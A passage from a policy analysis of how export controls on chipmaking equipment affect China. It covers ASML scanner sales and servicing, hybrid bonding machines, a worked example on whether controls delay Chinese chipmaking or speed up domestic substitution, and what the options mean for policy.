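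China's share of ASML's system sales also fell, from 33% in 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. This is weaker evidence because demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere raised ASML's total sales, and Chinese customers had bought many scanners before the rules tightened.

The Chinese government wanted its own scanners long before the controls. It backed SMEE's founding in 2002, started another lithography programme in 2008 and made EUV a goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch government blocked the first EUV sale. Those efforts produced no immersion scanner that chipmakers would use. The controls seem to have changed chipmakers' behaviour more than the state's ambitions, and the earlier efforts had probably lacked that change in behaviour.

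Export controls have delayed China's chipmaking, but they have also encouraged it to replace foreign equipment with its own. The delay is clearest in advanced logic, where EUV matters most, and the substitution is clearest in etching and deposition. Scanners are still the weakest part of China's equipment industry, so the controls have probably slowed its progress on advanced chips more than they have sped it up so far. That could change if the controls lead China to build a 7 nm-capable scanner several years earlier than it otherwise would have.

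An example shows how large that effect would have to be. Suppose that with ASML's continued support, China makes 100 units of advanced chips a year from 2027 to 2034, and that domestic scanners let it make 200 a year from 2035. A servicing ban cuts output to 60 a year but brings the domestic scanners forward by m years. Over the eight years through 2034, China makes 800 units without the ban and 60 × (8 − m) + 200 × m with it. The totals are equal when m is about 2.3. If the ban speeds up domestic scanners by less than that, China makes fewer chips over the period. A government that considers the next few years of AI development the most important might accept a larger speed-up in exchange for reducing China's output early on.

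### What each view implies for policy

| Measure | If controls mainly buy time | If controls mainly speed up substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of older immersion scanners | Ban them, because they can make 7 nm-class chips | Allow them, so that SMIC has little reason to rely on Chinese scanners |
| Servicing of installed scanners | Ban it before Chinese scanners can replace them | Keep it, at least for factories that make older chips |
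| Bonding machines | Control them before Huawei stacks AI chips in 2030 | Leave them uncontrolled, so that Chinese makers gain fewer customers |

There is evidence both for and against banning scanner sales to China. The AI Futures Project points out that China can expand 7 nm production only with imported scanners until its own are good enough, which favours a ban. It also says that an ASML scanner is overwhelmingly the best economic choice for any Chinese chipmaker that can get one, which supports ASML's argument that sales hold back its Chinese competitors. ASML may be able to absorb the cost of a ban. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the MATCH Act threatens €5–7 billion of sales but that ASML could make up most of that by selling to other customers, according to ABC News.

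A servicing ban would have the quickest effect, but its value would fall over time. Existing rules stop ASML from using controlled American spare parts in China, according to its former chief executive Peter Wennink. Potkin (2026) notes that working domestic scanners would give Chinese chipmakers an alternative if Western governments restricted servicing further. If UBS is right about high-volume production, that alternative could arrive between 2028 and 2031.

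Sources disagree about which bonding machines are currently controlled. B.W. Yang described strict controls on die-to-wafer machines, but Epoch AI lists both die-to-wafer and wafer-to-wafer machines as uncontrolled. Sales figures fit Epoch AI's account better. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in die-to-wafer hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, though Besi also sells other machines. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei may have chosen to bond whole wafers for technical or cost reasons.

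New controls on bonding equipment would hardly affect the number of Ascend processors made before 2030, because none will use stacked logic until then. They could slow Huawei's work on phone chips and the practice it gains for later AI chips. Existing controls cover some machines that make through-silicon vias, which Huawei will need more of if it goes beyond two layers. China is also developing replacements, and Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

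The United States would need European help to control bonding machines, since two of their makers, EVG and Besi, are Austrian and Dutch. The MATCH Act could make that help harder to get. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions rather than have one country impose them, according to IO+.

### Uses where adequate chips are enough

Ahmad and Wagner argue that Chinese chips could matter strategically without matching TSMC's if they are good enough for phones, networking, running AI models and security-sensitive work. Their argument is based on what such users need. They don't name any military system that uses SMIC's chips, so it isn't evidence that these users already have suitable ones.

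The Chinese government could plausibly get enough chips for military and intelligence work despite export controls. If it took 1% of the 1.5 million Huawei Ascend processors that Epoch AI expects in 2026, it would have 15,000, nearly enough for two of Huawei's 8,192-processor SuperPoDs. It could accept slower chips and higher electricity bills in return for a supply that no foreign government can cut off. Export controls that reduced China's total output by a third would barely affect the government if it had first claim on the rest. They would matter much more if military or intelligence work came to depend on training the largest AI models, which takes far more processors.
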